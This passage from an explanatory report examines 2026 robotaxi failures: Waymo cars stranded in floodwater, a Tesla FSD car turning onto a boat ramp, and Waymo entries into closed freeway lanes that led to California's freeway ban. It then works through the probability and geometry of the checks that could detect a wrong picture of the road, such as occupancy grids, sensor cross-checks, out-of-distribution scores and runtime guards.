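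It might seem that a company has to fix one problem or the other, but a single rule can produce both. Suppose the software stops whenever its estimate of the depth is above a fixed threshold. Suppose also that its estimates are right on average but have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 centimetres. The car meets a harmless puddle 12 centimetres deep and, on another day, a dangerous flood 35 centimetres deep. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the results are:

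| Threshold for stopping | Chance of stopping needlessly at the puddle | Chance of driving into the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 76% | 0.1% |
| 15 cm | 38% | 2% |
| 25 cm | 10% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold prevents most entries into deep water but leaves the car stuck at shallow puddles, and raising it does the reverse. Because the estimates are so poor, no setting works well for both deep water and puddles.

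Better measurements would make both mistakes less common. If the typical measurement error were 5 centimetres instead of 10, a car with a 20-centimetre threshold would stop at the puddle about 5% of the time and drive into the flood about 0.1% of the time.

Entering a flood is far worse than stopping at a puddle, so the argument for cautious braking at a drawbridge applies here too. It favours setting a low threshold for stopping and accepting many needless stops until the measurements improve.

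Waymo hasn't said that its cars use a depth threshold, and the Austin stops could have had other causes, such as software mistaking a reflection for a hole. A simple threshold also doesn't explain the two cars that stopped in the larger puddle very well, because it should have stopped them before they entered the water. They may have detected the depth only once their wheels were in it, or underestimated it from a distance and corrected the estimate too late.

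### Ways to measure the depth

The columnist Brad Templeton has argued in Forbes that working out the depth of water should be easy for a car with 3D sensors, according to PulseAugur's *Waymo robotaxis struggle with flooded roads, prompting service halts and recall*. The geometry supports him, at least for standing water. Its surface is level, so the height of the water's edge gives the height of the whole surface. If the lidar can locate that edge on dry road or a kerb, and the stored map includes the height of the road, the car can subtract one from the other:

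depth = height of the water's edge − mapped height of the road

If the water's edge is 12.40 metres above sea level and the lowest point of an underpass is at 11.95, the water there is 45 centimetres deep. This calculation doesn't require any lidar echoes from the water. If each height has a typical error of 3.5 centimetres and the two errors are independent, the depth has a typical error of about 5 centimetres, the figure that worked well in the example above.

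This makes the map prior useful, whereas at an open drawbridge it makes the car more likely to drive on. But any error in the map carries over into the calculated depth. If the flood has washed away the road, the car will calculate the depth above asphalt that is no longer there. Flowing water isn't always level, and the method doesn't measure the strength of the current, so it would have been less reliable on the road in San Antonio than in a flooded underpass.

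Other vehicles provide a rough check on the water's depth. Water that reaches the centre of a wheel with a radius of 33 centimetres is about 33 centimetres deep at that spot. The software has to allow for the vehicle's lane and type, since a lorry can cross water that would float a car. Even so, this evidence would have favoured the left lane under the bridge in Atlanta.

Engineers can also add sensors, though each has its limits. Some Land Rovers have ultrasonic sensors in the door mirrors that measure the distance down to the water. Subtracting this from the height of the mirror gives the depth, but only once the car is in the water. Cameras with polarising filters can help to find water, though even a perfect one would show only whether water is present. They use the fact that water reflects horizontally polarised light more strongly than vertically polarised light. At 5 metres the difference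 is large, with about 30% of the horizontally polarised light reflected and 10% of the vertically polarised light. At 40 metres, where a car on a fast road needs the information, the difference is smaller, at about 85% and 75%.

Waymo's cars can also learn about the road surface by driving on it. Waymo said in 2025 that each car adjusts its speed and braking when it detects less grip, and shares what it learns about the weather with other Waymos in the city. Sharing could keep a second car out of a flood that had trapped the first, although Waymo's fleet failed to protect a second car from the towed pickup in Phoenix. It can't help the first car, which may already be in deep water by the time it detects a loss of grip. Waymo tests these abilities on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, but it doesn't appear to have published how accurately its cars estimate depth.

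### The final remedy and the November storms

Waymo resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September 2026. It had made its weather alerts respond faster and updated the software to detect floodwater better and change course, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). On 14 October it opened the service to everyone in the city, according to its *From the road* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) lists the new ability to detect floodwater among the updates for which Waymo had paused service. By then Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

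In April the car detected the water and drove on, so better detection alone would not necessarily have stopped it. The updates may have improved the car's estimate of depth or made the planner more likely to stop, but Waymo hasn't explained which. No amended recall filing describing the final remedy appears to be public as of early December 2026.

The April recall already covered sixth-generation systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that the sixth-generation system in Waymo's new Ojai taxi is meant to fix the trouble with floods, but any improvement has to come from changes made since the recall.

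The first severe public test came in San Francisco on 18 November, when 58.7 millimetres of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as it normally gets in all of November. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but the mayor said at least five still got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One stopped in the shallowest lane of a flooded junction and blocked everyone else. A passenger in another said staff spent half an hour trying to move the car before they steered it remotely into the right-hand lane.

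Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If a car refused to cross shallow water, it repeated the Austin mistake, possibly because Waymo lowered its tolerance for water after San Antonio, but if it stalled in deep water, it made the San Antonio mistake at lower speed. The videos don't show which happened, and some of the five cars may have refused while others stalled. None appears to have been swept away, which is somewhat reassuring, but city streets are a weak test of a defect that Waymo had linked to faster roads.

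The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms. Seven months after the accident, the company still handled floods partly by keeping cars off the road. The pause doesn't prove that Waymo distrusts its new software, because the company said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews, and the mayor was also urging residents to avoid unnecessary travel.

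### The boat ramp

In February 2026, a Tesla headed for a lake from a road that was not flooded. Daniel Milligan, a former SpaceX engineer, was using FSD version 14.2.2.4 at night to reach a driveway. About fifty feet (15 metres) from the driveway, the car turned gently right onto a boat ramp and accelerated towards the water, and he braked. *FSD Tries to Drive Straight Into Lake* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Milligan later repeated the trip by day, in the same direction and with the same destination, and the car drove past the ramp.

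Two errors could have combined here. The software may have mistaken the ramp for the driveway and turned onto it, which would be a navigation error. That alone is harmless, since a car can drive safely on a paved boat ramp as far as the water. Accelerating towards the lake suggests a perception failure, in which the software either didn't detect the water or misjudged where the ramp ended.

Milligan said he would have liked to see what the car would have done, but that it felt as if the car was going for a swim. As in the near misses at railway crossings, the car might still have stopped by itself. A frame from the video shows a speed of 7 mph, from which it needs only about 2.4 metres to stop on dry, level ground. Milligan was still clearly right to brake when he did, because a boat ramp slopes downwards and is often slimy near the water. If the tyres could slow the car by only 0.7 metres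 per second squared there, it would need about 8.5 metres to stop.

His daytime run shows that the car didn't turn onto the ramp on every approach. It also fits his guess that the software could detect the driveway ahead, or the lake, more clearly by day. The guess is reasonable because a camera-only car at night has to recognise dark water by the light of its headlights and nearby lamps.

But one run by night and one by day are weak evidence that darkness was the cause. If the light made no difference and the car turned onto the ramp half the time, it would still get the night run wrong and the day run right in one out of four such pairs. Other things may also have changed between the runs, such as the water level, the traffic or the car's estimate of its own position.

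A second run at night would have been the most useful addition. If the car had then driven past the ramp, darkness alone couldn't have been the explanation. If three of six runs failed, with three runs at night and three by day, the chance that all the failures would happen at night by luck is 1 in 20. With five runs of each and five failures, it is 1 in 252. Even such a clear result wouldn't show whether the software had missed the lake or the driveway, because darkness hides both.

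Tesla could test this more safely by running the same software on the original night video, then on a copy with only the lake brightened and another with only the driveway brightened. If brightening the lake made the software stop the car on the ramp, and brightening the driveway made it drive past, both of Milligan's guesses would be right.

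## Closed freeway lanes and construction zones

A freeway lane that workers have closed for the night is usually dry, intact and empty, and both the stored map and the painted lines still show an open lane. Only cones, signs and perhaps a flashing arrow show that people may be working in it on foot. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or work zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026, and California then barred them from its freeways.

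### How a lane closes overnight

The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the US rulebook that also covers drawbridge signals, sets out a standard layout. On a freeway, the first warning sign should stand about a mile before the closure, with two more signs after it. Next comes a taper, a slanting row of cones that moves traffic out of the lane, usually with a flashing arrow board at its start. For limits of 45 mph and above, the rulebook gives its length as:

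taper length in feet = lane width in feet × speed limit in mph

For a 12-foot lane and a 65 mph limit, the taper is 780 feet (238 metres) long. Its cones should be no more than 65 feet (20 metres) apart, so each stands about 30 centimetres further into the lane than the last. After the taper, the cones run along the edge of the closed lane and can be twice as far apart.

Crews rarely repaint the lane lines for a single night's work. On longer jobs they paint new lines and grind off the old ones, which can leave scars that look like lines when the road is wet or the sun is low. On smaller roads, a worker called a flagger may direct traffic with a STOP/SLOW paddle. On freeways, police use traffic breaks, in which patrol cars weave across all the lanes to slow the vehicles behind them.

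### Map, painted lines or cones

When traffic cones disagree with the map, a self-driving car should normally follow the cones. A system that relies too heavily on its map will keep driving into the closed lane, as it would toward an open drawbridge.

An overnight closure leaves the painted lines unchanged, so checking them against the map won't reveal it. Software that treats the map and the lines as independent evidence that the lane is open could give them more weight than the cones. After a longer construction project, the new lines may be right and the map wrong, but the software has to distinguish the new lines from the marks left by the old ones.

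A cone doesn't always mean a lane is closed. Crews leave cones on the shoulder after finishing work, and passing lorries knock them into open lanes. A car that treated every cone as a closure would sometimes brake unnecessarily on a freeway. A row of cones alone also doesn't show which side is open, so the software has to infer this from the taper, the arrow board and the other traffic.

In April 2024, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco pulled over inside an area that cones had blocked off. Other cars followed it, some with human drivers, and six Waymos got stuck near a freeway on-ramp, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo described the spot as a safe location out of the traffic lane. The mistake is understandable because a coned-off area can look drivable and empty. Slowing down when the sensors can't confirm that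 there is road ahead would help at an open drawbridge, but it wouldn't keep a car out of a closed lane, where the sensors can confirm that the road is there.

### From Phoenix to the May suspension

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025 (Walford, 2026, *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*). The first incidents in Waymo's later recall filing (NHTSA, 2026, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*) happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

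On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a passenger, Elliot Slade, posted the next day that his Waymo had "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. Slade said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. His car was probably one of the seven, though Waymo's filing doesn't identify any passengers.

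Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. By 22 May it had publicly paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026). In June it recalled all 3,871 of its fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a driver.

Waymo told NHTSA that the new software was better at recognising work zones and gave more weight to avoiding them relative to other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Every affected car had the update by 29 June. According to Waymo's filing, its cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, but Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that public rides resumed only at the end of July. Waymo probably drove on freeways without paying passengers during the month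 in between.

### The autumn closures and the DMV's order

Closed-lane incidents continued after the fix. Waymo counted eight more between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November it updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three Waymos entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

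Also on 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. According to Walford, a patrol car moved to block it, and the Waymo changed lanes and slowed down. A traffic break is hard to interpret because there may be no cones or signs, so the software has to recognise the closure from how the police cars move. If it classifies them as slow traffic, overtaking looks reasonable, as it would if the software misclassified the queue at a drawbridge as parked vehicles.

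On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The order became public on 17 November. The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones with workers, vehicles and equipment present, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV cited the traffic break and three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and stressed that both came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

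Sources disagree about the date of the Burlingame entry. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) and Walford give 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) puts it in the week before 17 November. That would fit the three-car entry on 9 November, but KQED puts the traffic break in that week too. If the Burlingame entry was on 9 November, the DMV was responding to a failure that came after Waymo's latest update. If it was on 5 November, three Waymos entered a closure on two separate days in the same week.

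Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will review Waymo's corrections and decide whether to lift the restriction. Its announced conditions don't set a passing standard, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without error.

Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which by then included Miami and Austin. It kept its service running on ordinary streets and continued freeway testing with specialists at the wheel. The company pointed out that the Route 101 encounters had caused no collisions or injuries, and Potter quotes it calling the encounters "largely isolated incidents".

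At half a million trips a week, eleven incidents in forty days is about four per million trips. But most trips never come near a closed freeway lane, and Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars encountered. The DMV also had good reason to act before anyone was hurt, because the people at risk were workers on foot beside cars moving at freeway speed.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The remedy was still in development, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that an update addressing these issues had already reached the fleet. He may have meant the 6 November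 update, or the fix for a second recall, filed the same day as this one, which concerned police hand signals. On 30 November, Rivers still said the closed-lane recall had no final remedy. As with the flood recall, Waymo's interim measure was to keep the cars away from the hazard. As of early December, the company does not appear to have announced a return to freeways.

### Missed, misunderstood or recognised too late

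A car could enter a closed lane because its software didn't detect the cones, detected them but didn't recognise a closure, or recognised the closure too late.

Failure to detect the cones probably doesn't explain most of the cases. At 65 mph, a car needs about 85 metres to stop with hard braking. At that distance, a 71-centimetre freeway cone spans about 0.5°, which is 16 pixels for the camera in the drawbridge example and two or three lines for the lidar.

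The way the cars got in is better evidence. A car 2 metres wide that drove straight through a standard taper would hit six or seven cones. Beyond the taper, where the cones may be 40 metres apart, a car drifting sideways at 1 metre per second would take two seconds to cross the row. At freeway speed, it would travel 58 metres in that time and hit at least one cone. A car therefore has to steer to get through without hitting any, which suggests that the software had detected the cones as objects.

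According to Waymo, the seven cars in May drove between the cones. This isn't conclusive, because cones can be missing or widely spaced, and a slower car needs a smaller gap. Slade also described his car blasting through the cones, which suggests that at least one car hit some.

The explanation that the cars recognised the closures too late has even less support. At 65 mph, a car has nearly a minute in the last mile before the taper and another eight seconds in the taper itself, and it only has to change lanes. Even a car that recognised the closure late should then have slowed down or left the lane. But in its first recall, Waymo described cars that drove "at speed" in work zones, and in its second, it described cars that could enter a closed lane and keep driving. Hawkins described one car that rolled through without braking.

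The evidence best supports the second explanation, that the software detected the cones but failed to recognise a closure. In its June filing, Waymo listed "failing to recognize the construction zone" as one cause of the May entries. It joined this with "and/or" to another cause, that the software had "inappropriately" prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. That would be a planning failure, which could have sent a car into a lane the software had identified as closed.

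A made-up example shows how similar the two can look from outside. Suppose traffic ahead slows suddenly, and the planner can brake hard, which carries a penalty of 3, or swerve into an empty lane behind the cones. Entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 100. If a perception failure leads the software to put the chance of a closure at only 2%, the expected penalty for swerving is 2, so the planner swerves. But if the engineers or the training have set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 2 instead of 100, the planner will swerve even when the software puts the chance of a closure at 100%.

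Waymo hasn't published which cause applied to which car, but it told NHTSA that the cars in the Phoenix entries did not recognise the ramp closure signs, which is a perception failure. For the autumn entries, Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which he credits to the DMV but links to the new recall filing. Recognition therefore seems to have remained part of the problem after the June update. Nothing published points to a prediction failure.

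The entries came in clusters, like the two collisions with the towed pickup in Phoenix, with five cars in one day in April, seven in May and three in November. The first car to enter a closure could in principle warn the others, but only if its software detects that it has entered one.

### Closure data, and why it can be wrong

A car can also receive news of a closure before its sensors detect the first sign. Many US road agencies publish live feeds of roadworks in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange, which the US Department of Transportation developed with states and companies. Each entry gives the stretch of road, the start and end times and, if the agency knows, which lanes are closed. It can also show whether the times and positions are verified or estimated. A robotaxi company can match the entries to its own map, then route cars around the closure or raise the system's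 prior probability that the lane is closed.

A feed often lists closures as planned rather than as they happen. A contractor may book a lane from 9 p.m., wait two hours for rain to pass and close it at 11. Another crew may start early, close a different lane or forget to report that it has finished. If an agency rounds locations to the nearest tenth of a mile, the taper could also start 80 metres before the listed point, a distance a car covers in nearly three seconds at 65 mph. At that speed, a car can travel almost 9 kilometres between updates if the feed updates every five minutes. Emergency closures may not appear until someone has time to enter them.

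A missing entry is worse than a false one, because the car has to recognise the closure by itself, whereas a false entry only sends it on a needless detour. Suppose one night-time freeway trip in 100 would meet a closed lane, and the feed lists nine closures out of ten. In 10,000 trips, the feed would list 90 closures and miss 10. The software should therefore treat an entry as a good reason to avoid a lane, but it shouldn't discount cones because the feed lists no closure. The cars' own sensors can help fill gaps in the feed if the system can detect that the road no longer matches its map.

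Better use of schedules might have kept the cars out of the Phoenix closures, which crews had planned in advance. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify such closures and keep cars out of them. The company hasn't disclosed which feeds it uses, so outsiders can't tell whether its data lacked the closures its cars entered in the autumn or the cars went in despite a warning.

Under rules announced in April 2026, California officials can send driverless-car companies the boundaries of an area that their cars must not enter during an emergency, and any car already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules are for public safety incidents, so they don't replace a feed of routine roadworks. They would probably not help much with a traffic break either,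 because it moves along the freeway and may be over within minutes.

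## How a system can detect that its picture is wrong

A self-driving car can usually detect a broken camera because the images stop, but a wrong picture of the road causes no such fault, and the car carries on as normal. To detect the error, the software has to compare the picture with something else, such as the area its sensors have confirmed as clear, the expected shape of the ground, readings from a second sensor, the scenes in its training data or the stored map.

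Each comparison catches only some errors. Waymo and Tesla don't appear to publish how often these checks fail in their cars, so outsiders have to work out most of their limits from geometry and probability.

### Confirming that the road is clear

Software that lists objects and assumes everything else is empty will drive into whatever it fails to detect. An occupancy grid reverses that assumption. The software divides the ground around the car into cells, perhaps 20 centimetres across, and marks them all as unknown. A lidar echo from the road surface is evidence that a cell is clear, and an echo from higher up is evidence of an object. The software adds up this evidence for each cell:

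new log-odds = old log-odds + log (probability of the reading if clear / probability if not clear)

Suppose a cell starts with even odds of being clear, and each road echo is four times as likely if the cell is clear as if it isn't. After three echoes, the odds that it is clear are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. A cell with no echoes stays at 50%, and the planner should treat it as unconfirmed.

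The planner can then keep the car slow enough to stop within the confirmed area. With a half-second delay followed by hard braking, a car can stop within 30 metres from 58 km/h and within 15 metres from 39 km/h. This rule would slow the car for an open bridge, a construction pit or a stretch of road hidden behind a lorry, even if the software recognised none of them.

But the calculation assumes that each echo is new evidence. A misaligned lidar can repeat the same error on every scan, and at ten scans a second the software would assign a 98.5% probability to a false result within a third of a second. Engineers can limit this overconfidence by capping the log-odds or by giving less weight to repeated readings from the same angle.

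A flat grid also discards height, so the road under a lowered gate arm can look clear. A three-dimensional grid can mark the arm as occupied, but it needs far more cells. With 20-centimetre cells, a flat grid covering an area 100 metres square has 250,000 cells, and extending it to a height of 4 metres raises that to 5 million. Neither grid would keep a car out of a freeway lane that is closed but empty.

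### Detecting missing ground

An occupancy grid leaves both an open bridge and a patch of wet asphalt unconfirmed. A missing-ground detector checks for evidence that the road drops away. It fits a surface to the road near the car, where there are plenty of echoes, and calculates the distance at which each lidar line should meet that surface further ahead. It then compares the calculated distances with the measured ones.

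An echo from farther away than expected isn't enough to identify a gap, because a downhill slope can cause one too. If the road started to fall at 2% just in front of the car, lines from a roof lidar that should land at 50, 60 and 70 metres would land at 100, 150 and 233 instead. At the 50-metre drawbridge gap, all three would hit the far bank at 93 metres. The detector therefore has to compare several lines to see whether the echoes spread out, as they do on a hill, or bunch together, as they do at a gap with a solid far bank.

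A camera can provide similar evidence as the car moves. The software assumes that every point in the lane lies on the road surface and calculates how far each should shift between two images. If the car moves 2 metres, a point on the road 43 metres away shifts by about 3 pixels in images from the camera used for the drawbridge example. A point on the far bank that appears in the same place in the first image shifts by only 1.4 pixels. The software can measure that difference in good light, but not if the image shows only darkness or smooth water.

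A detector that looks for a drop may also miss a washed-out road under floodwater, because the water's surface is level.

### Comparing independent sensors

Two sensors can check each other if both measure the same thing. The software divides the difference between their estimates by the error it would normally expect:

disagreement = |a − b| / √(σa² + σb²)

Here a and b are the estimates, and σa and σb are their typical errors. Suppose lidar puts an object at 40 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and the camera software puts it at 52 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres. The disagreement is then about 3, meaning that the 12-metre gap is about three times the combined typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone produces a disagreement at least that large about once in 370 comparisons, which is a reason to suspect a fault.

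When two sensors disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can break the tie, but the majority can be wrong. In thick fog, for example, a camera and a lidar might both miss a lorry that the radar has detected.

Waymo says its experience shows that safe driverless operation at scale requires cameras, lidar and radar together. The benefit of combining sensors depends on how often they miss the same hazards. If two sensors each miss 1% of hazards independently, both miss only 0.01% of them. But if half of each sensor's misses are of the same hazards, such as those obscured by heavy rain, both miss about 0.5%, or 50 times as many.

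Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the simple multiplication naive for this reason. They accept that varied systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but argue that testers can't feasibly prove the failures independent, because some situations are hard for every component to interpret. Their example is the pedestrian whom a human driver's car threw into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, a scene unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

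Sensors can also agree on what is there while the software misinterprets what it means. In the freeway closures, better agreement about where the cones were wouldn't have shown the software that the lane was closed. Only the camera can read a sign or tell red from green, so lidar and radar can't check its reading of a signal.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a scene is

The software can also measure how much a scene differs from its training data. Engineers call sensor data that is unlike the training data an out-of-distribution input. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a system trained on dry roads and wet roads. The system may mishandle a frozen road, which is very different from both, or a damp road, which falls between them.

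A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

score = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The list x holds the numbers a neural network uses to represent the current scene, and μ holds their averages over the training scenes. The matrix Σ records how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If a scene is three standard deviations from average on one number and four on another, and the two don't vary together, its score is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

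Using one overall average can fail on Koopman's damp road, which would get a low score because it lies midway between dry and wet. Measuring the distance to each group separately and using the smaller distance avoids this problem, provided the groups are compact enough.

To set the alarm threshold, engineers can score 100,000 ordinary scenes that they kept out of training. If they accept false alarms on 0.1% of scenes, they place the threshold so that 100 of these scenes score above it. They don't need examples of dangerous scenes to set the threshold, but they do need them to measure how many the check would detect. The threshold becomes unreliable when ordinary driving changes, such as when the cars move to a city with snow.

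A familiar-looking scene can still be dangerous. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The person, the pole and the sign are all common in training data. After stopping, the car may drive past the fixed sign, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the other sign to "slow". If the network represents both scenes with similar numbers, the score won't distinguish them.

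Software can also look for unusual errors in its forecasts. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats this as the problem of detecting when the pattern of errors changes. Its method allows for more than one normal pattern, since forecasts may be less accurate at a busy junction than on an empty road.

A simple version keeps a running total of forecast errors. Suppose the software adds 2 for a bad forecast, subtracts 0.5 for a good one, never lets the total fall below zero and raises an alarm when it exceeds 5. Three bad forecasts in a row trigger the alarm, while four good forecasts cancel a single bad one. This might have helped with the towed pickup in Phoenix, if the software kept forecasting that the pickup would leave the lane.

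Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays real ones. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), engineers first choose a tolerable rate of false alarms, then look for the test with the shortest delay. With one forecast a second, the running total takes three seconds to raise an alarm. A car at 72 km/h travels 60 metres in three seconds but needs only 43 metres to stop, so this method is too slow for a drawbridge that the car has only just detected.

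### Comparing the road with the map

To check the map against the road, the software first works out the car's position. It then calculates where the mapped kerbs, poles and lane lines should appear and checks whether the sensors have detected them there. It also has to look for things that aren't on the map, such as cones and barriers.

A single missing line proves little, because dirt or glare may have hidden it. Suppose the sensors detect an existing line 90% of the time and correctly report a removed one as missing 95% of the time. Each failure to find the line then multiplies the odds that it has gone by 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. If one mapped line in 1,000 has disappeared, the probability rises as more cars pass:

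| Cars that fail to find the line | Probability that it has gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 89% |

This works for a line that crews have removed permanently, if the cars' errors are independent. But a drawbridge may close again before the fourth car arrives, and the first car into a work zone can't use observations from later ones. Waymo says it updates its maps continuously and that having a map lets the onboard computer focus on changes such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

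The car's estimate of its own position can also hide a change in the road. If workers move a kerb by half a metre and the software uses that kerb to locate the car, it may shift the car's position on the map so that the kerb still matches. Using many landmarks makes this less likely.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

A check can have low error rates and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that once every 100,000 kilometres, a car meets a scene that makes its picture of the road dangerously wrong. The system checks once per kilometre, detects 95% of these scenes and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks. Over 100,000 kilometres, it would raise about 100 false alarms and about one correct one.

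Over 100,000 kilometres, the detector catches 0.95 real surprises on average and raises about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. This is because real surprises are rare. Similarly, a suspicious lidar reading at the drawbridge usually had a harmless explanation because the bridge was usually down.

There are two ways to improve the ratio, reducing the false-alarm rate or requiring two checks to agree:

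| Design | Real surprises detected per 100,000 km | False alarms per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| One check, 0.1% false alarms | 0.95 | 100 |
| One check, 0.001% false alarms | 0.95 | 1 |
| Two independent checks that must agree, 0.1% each | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| The same two checks, sharing a tenth of their false alarms | 0.90 | 10 |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because the same wet road can cause false alarms from both a missing-ground detector and an out-of-distribution score. Even so, requiring both to agree removes 90% of the false alarms and misses only a few more real surprises.

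A real car needs far more than one check per kilometre. At 50 km/h, ten checks a second is 720 per kilometre. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate per check and independent errors, the car would have at least one false alarm in just over half of all kilometres. Engineers would need a much lower rate per check or a rule that the car acts on a warning only if it persists.

Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on what the car does after each one. A robotaxi driving 300 kilometres a day would have one about every three days. If it slowed slightly, passengers would barely notice, but an emergency stop on a freeway could cause a crash.

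### Guards that check the planned path

A runtime guard, such as Waymo's onboard checking layer, is a separate program that checks each planned path before the car follows it. It can use simpler logic than the planning software. For example, it can block a path if it calculates that the car would hit a detected object or exceed the grip of its tyres. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai argues for using more than a single AI system, because "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" and a moving car can't start over.

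A guard that relies on the planner's world model shares that model's errors, so it will approve a path through a pedestrian whom perception has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a guard that keeps a drone inside a fixed area. An ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position without AI, but a guard for a car needs the positions of other road users.

Waymo calls its AI-based layer independent, but hasn't said whether that layer has its own perception. Engineers could give a guard its own sensors, or run different perception software on the same sensor data. The guard could also use a simpler world model, because it can put a safety margin around an object without classifying it as a bicycle or a pedestrian. But two world models will sometimes differ when nothing is wrong, and the guard would then stop the car needlessly.

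Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, is close to the simplest kind of guard. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the American Automobile Association tested it and found it somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against vehicles crossing at junctions. It can also brake harshly for something harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a middle layer that acts earlier. If the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the middle layer could treat it as a possible hazard and change lanes. The emergency brake would then rarely have to act.

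A guard that only looks for collisions would miss most of the failures described so far. A car may have nothing to hit at an open drawbridge, and the closed freeway lanes were often empty. A better guard would require confirmation that there is road ahead and check for closures and water. This would make it more complicated, and detecting closures and water would probably need AI too.

The guard's assumptions also have to match current conditions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that predicting the road accurately isn't enough if the system can't work out how fading visibility or a weaker sensor affects safety. For instance, a guard that assumes dry asphalt could approve a speed because it calculates that the car can stop in 43 metres, when on wet asphalt the car would need 77.

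### Finding rare cases before a car meets them

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera can work as designed and still fail to show a red light against a low sun. The standard calls circumstances like the low sun "triggering conditions". Engineers list the ones they can think of, test the system against them and change the design or restrict where the car drives. They then search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed.

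An edge case is a rare or new situation that needs special attention in the design. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) note in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that the standard sets no numerical definition of the term. They also distinguish searching recorded data for edge cases from using expert knowledge to find them. An engineer can list every movable bridge in a city without waiting for a car to meet an open one, and this should be one of the easiest ways to find the drawbridge problem.

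Searching recorded drives can find cases that no expert thought of. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of 4,021 difficult driving segments this way. In a test of the method, automated rules and AI models searched 6.4 million miles of driving and selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, or 0.03% of the original distance.

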